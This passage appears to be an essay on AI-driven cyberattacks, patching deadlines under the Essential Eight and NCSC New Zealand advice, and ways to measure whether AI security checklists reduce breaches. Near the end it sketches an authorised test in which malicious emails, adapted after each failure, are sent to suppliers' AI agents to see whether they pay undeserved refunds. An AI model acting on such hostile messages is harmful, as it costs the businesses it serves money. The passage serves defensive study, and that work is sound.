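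Most of the AI-driven attacks relied on deceiving people. Deepfakes and other impersonation made up 45% of the attacks, and AI-generated phishing and other messages made up 17%. Another 19% involved AI-enabled malware. Suppose someone clones the voice of the retailer's head of support and phones a programmer to ask for a higher refund cap. Requiring a second person to confirm every such change through the company's own systems would help, but patching wouldn't.

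Attackers may keep an advantage for some years. IBM's report cites a University of California, Berkeley survey in which AI and security researchers expected the balance to clearly favour attackers within two years but barely favour them after ten. This is weak evidence, because only 34 of the 129 people who opened the survey completed it.

### Whether fixed lists are obsolete

NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* warns that advanced AI is cutting the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation from days to hours. A fixed patching deadline can therefore become too slow. The Essential Eight gives organisations 48 hours to install the most urgent fixes for online services. An organisation that takes the full 48 hours is safe if attackers need five days to write an exploit, but if they need 10 hours, it is exposed for 38 hours while still meeting the requirement.

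The maturity levels have a similar weakness because each is tied to a type of attacker. If widely available tools become as adaptive as a skilled person, an organisation at Level One may face attacks that only Level Three was meant to address.

The Australian government wants agencies to first fix the security basics they have neglected. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier*, it issued a mandatory advisory telling them to follow the Essential Eight and the Information Security Manual. The government expects a "vulnerability storm" in which new flaws appear faster than organisations can patch them, but says agencies don't need the most advanced AI models to stay protected. New Zealand's advice is similar. Only three of its 15 actions involve using AI for defence, and the rest are ordinary measures such as secure settings, patching, replacing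 old systems and practising for incidents.

The government has the stronger case for most organisations. An AI attacker that scans thousands of companies will find the ones with old flaws first, and faster attacks make those flaws more dangerous. Most federal agencies still fall short of Level Two. But the government's advice doesn't much help an organisation that has already done the basics, because new flaws may appear faster than it can patch them.

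The items on the lists therefore still make sense, apart from some of the numbers. New Zealand recommends installing patches automatically where the operational impact is low, which removes most of the delay. Where automatic updates are too risky, an organisation needs another way to reduce exposure, such as taking a vulnerable service offline until someone has tested the fix. Any list that omits monitoring should add it, because a defender who can't patch within hours has to detect the intruder instead.

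### How to measure the effect of an AI checklist

The quickest useful study would add the comparison missing from IBM's figure, with firms that had no AI breach. For every policyholder that reports an AI breach, an insurer could pick four that didn't, matched by size, industry, type of AI system and ordinary IT security. It would then compare the answers each had given about AI controls before the breach, so that hindsight couldn't affect them. Matching would remove some of the difference between careful and careless firms, but probably not all of it.

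Random assignment would much more reliably remove the bias that arises when careful firms are more likely to adopt the practices. Suppose a large company wants its 2,800 suppliers to adopt the eight practices but can only help half of them at a time. It randomly picks 1,400 to start now, and the rest start in two years. Researchers then compare the two groups as assigned, including firms that never finished the work, because comparing only the firms that complied would again over-represent careful ones.

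AI breaches are rare, so a trial of the checklist needs many firms. If 2% of suppliers have a breach in a normal year and the checklist halves that rate, a one-year trial needs about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A two-year trial needs about 1,200 per group, so 1,400 would be enough. If the checklist prevented only a fifth of breaches, the trial would probably miss the effect.

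Researchers also can't rely on the number of incidents that firms report, because the checklist makes firms better at noticing them. Suppose there are 28 real incidents among firms that follow the checklist and 28 among firms that don't. If the first group finds 24 because it keeps better logs, and the second finds 8, the checklist would seem to have tripled the number of incidents even though it had no effect on them. An outside team should look for incidents the same way in both groups, for example by checking a random sample of refunds against delivery records.

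A cheaper trial could measure how often simulated attacks succeed. With permission, testers would send the same set of malicious emails to every supplier's agent and adapt them after each failure. If 60% of agents without the checklist and 40% of those with it paid an undeserved refund, about 95 suppliers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The result would only cover the kinds of attack the testers tried, but researchers could repeat the trial every year with new ones.

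Any of these studies would be easier if companies shared what they know about incidents. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' paper ranked better sharing second in importance, after deterrence. An insurer may know which clients filed claims but not which model they ran, and the model's supplier may have logs of the attack without knowing what it cost.
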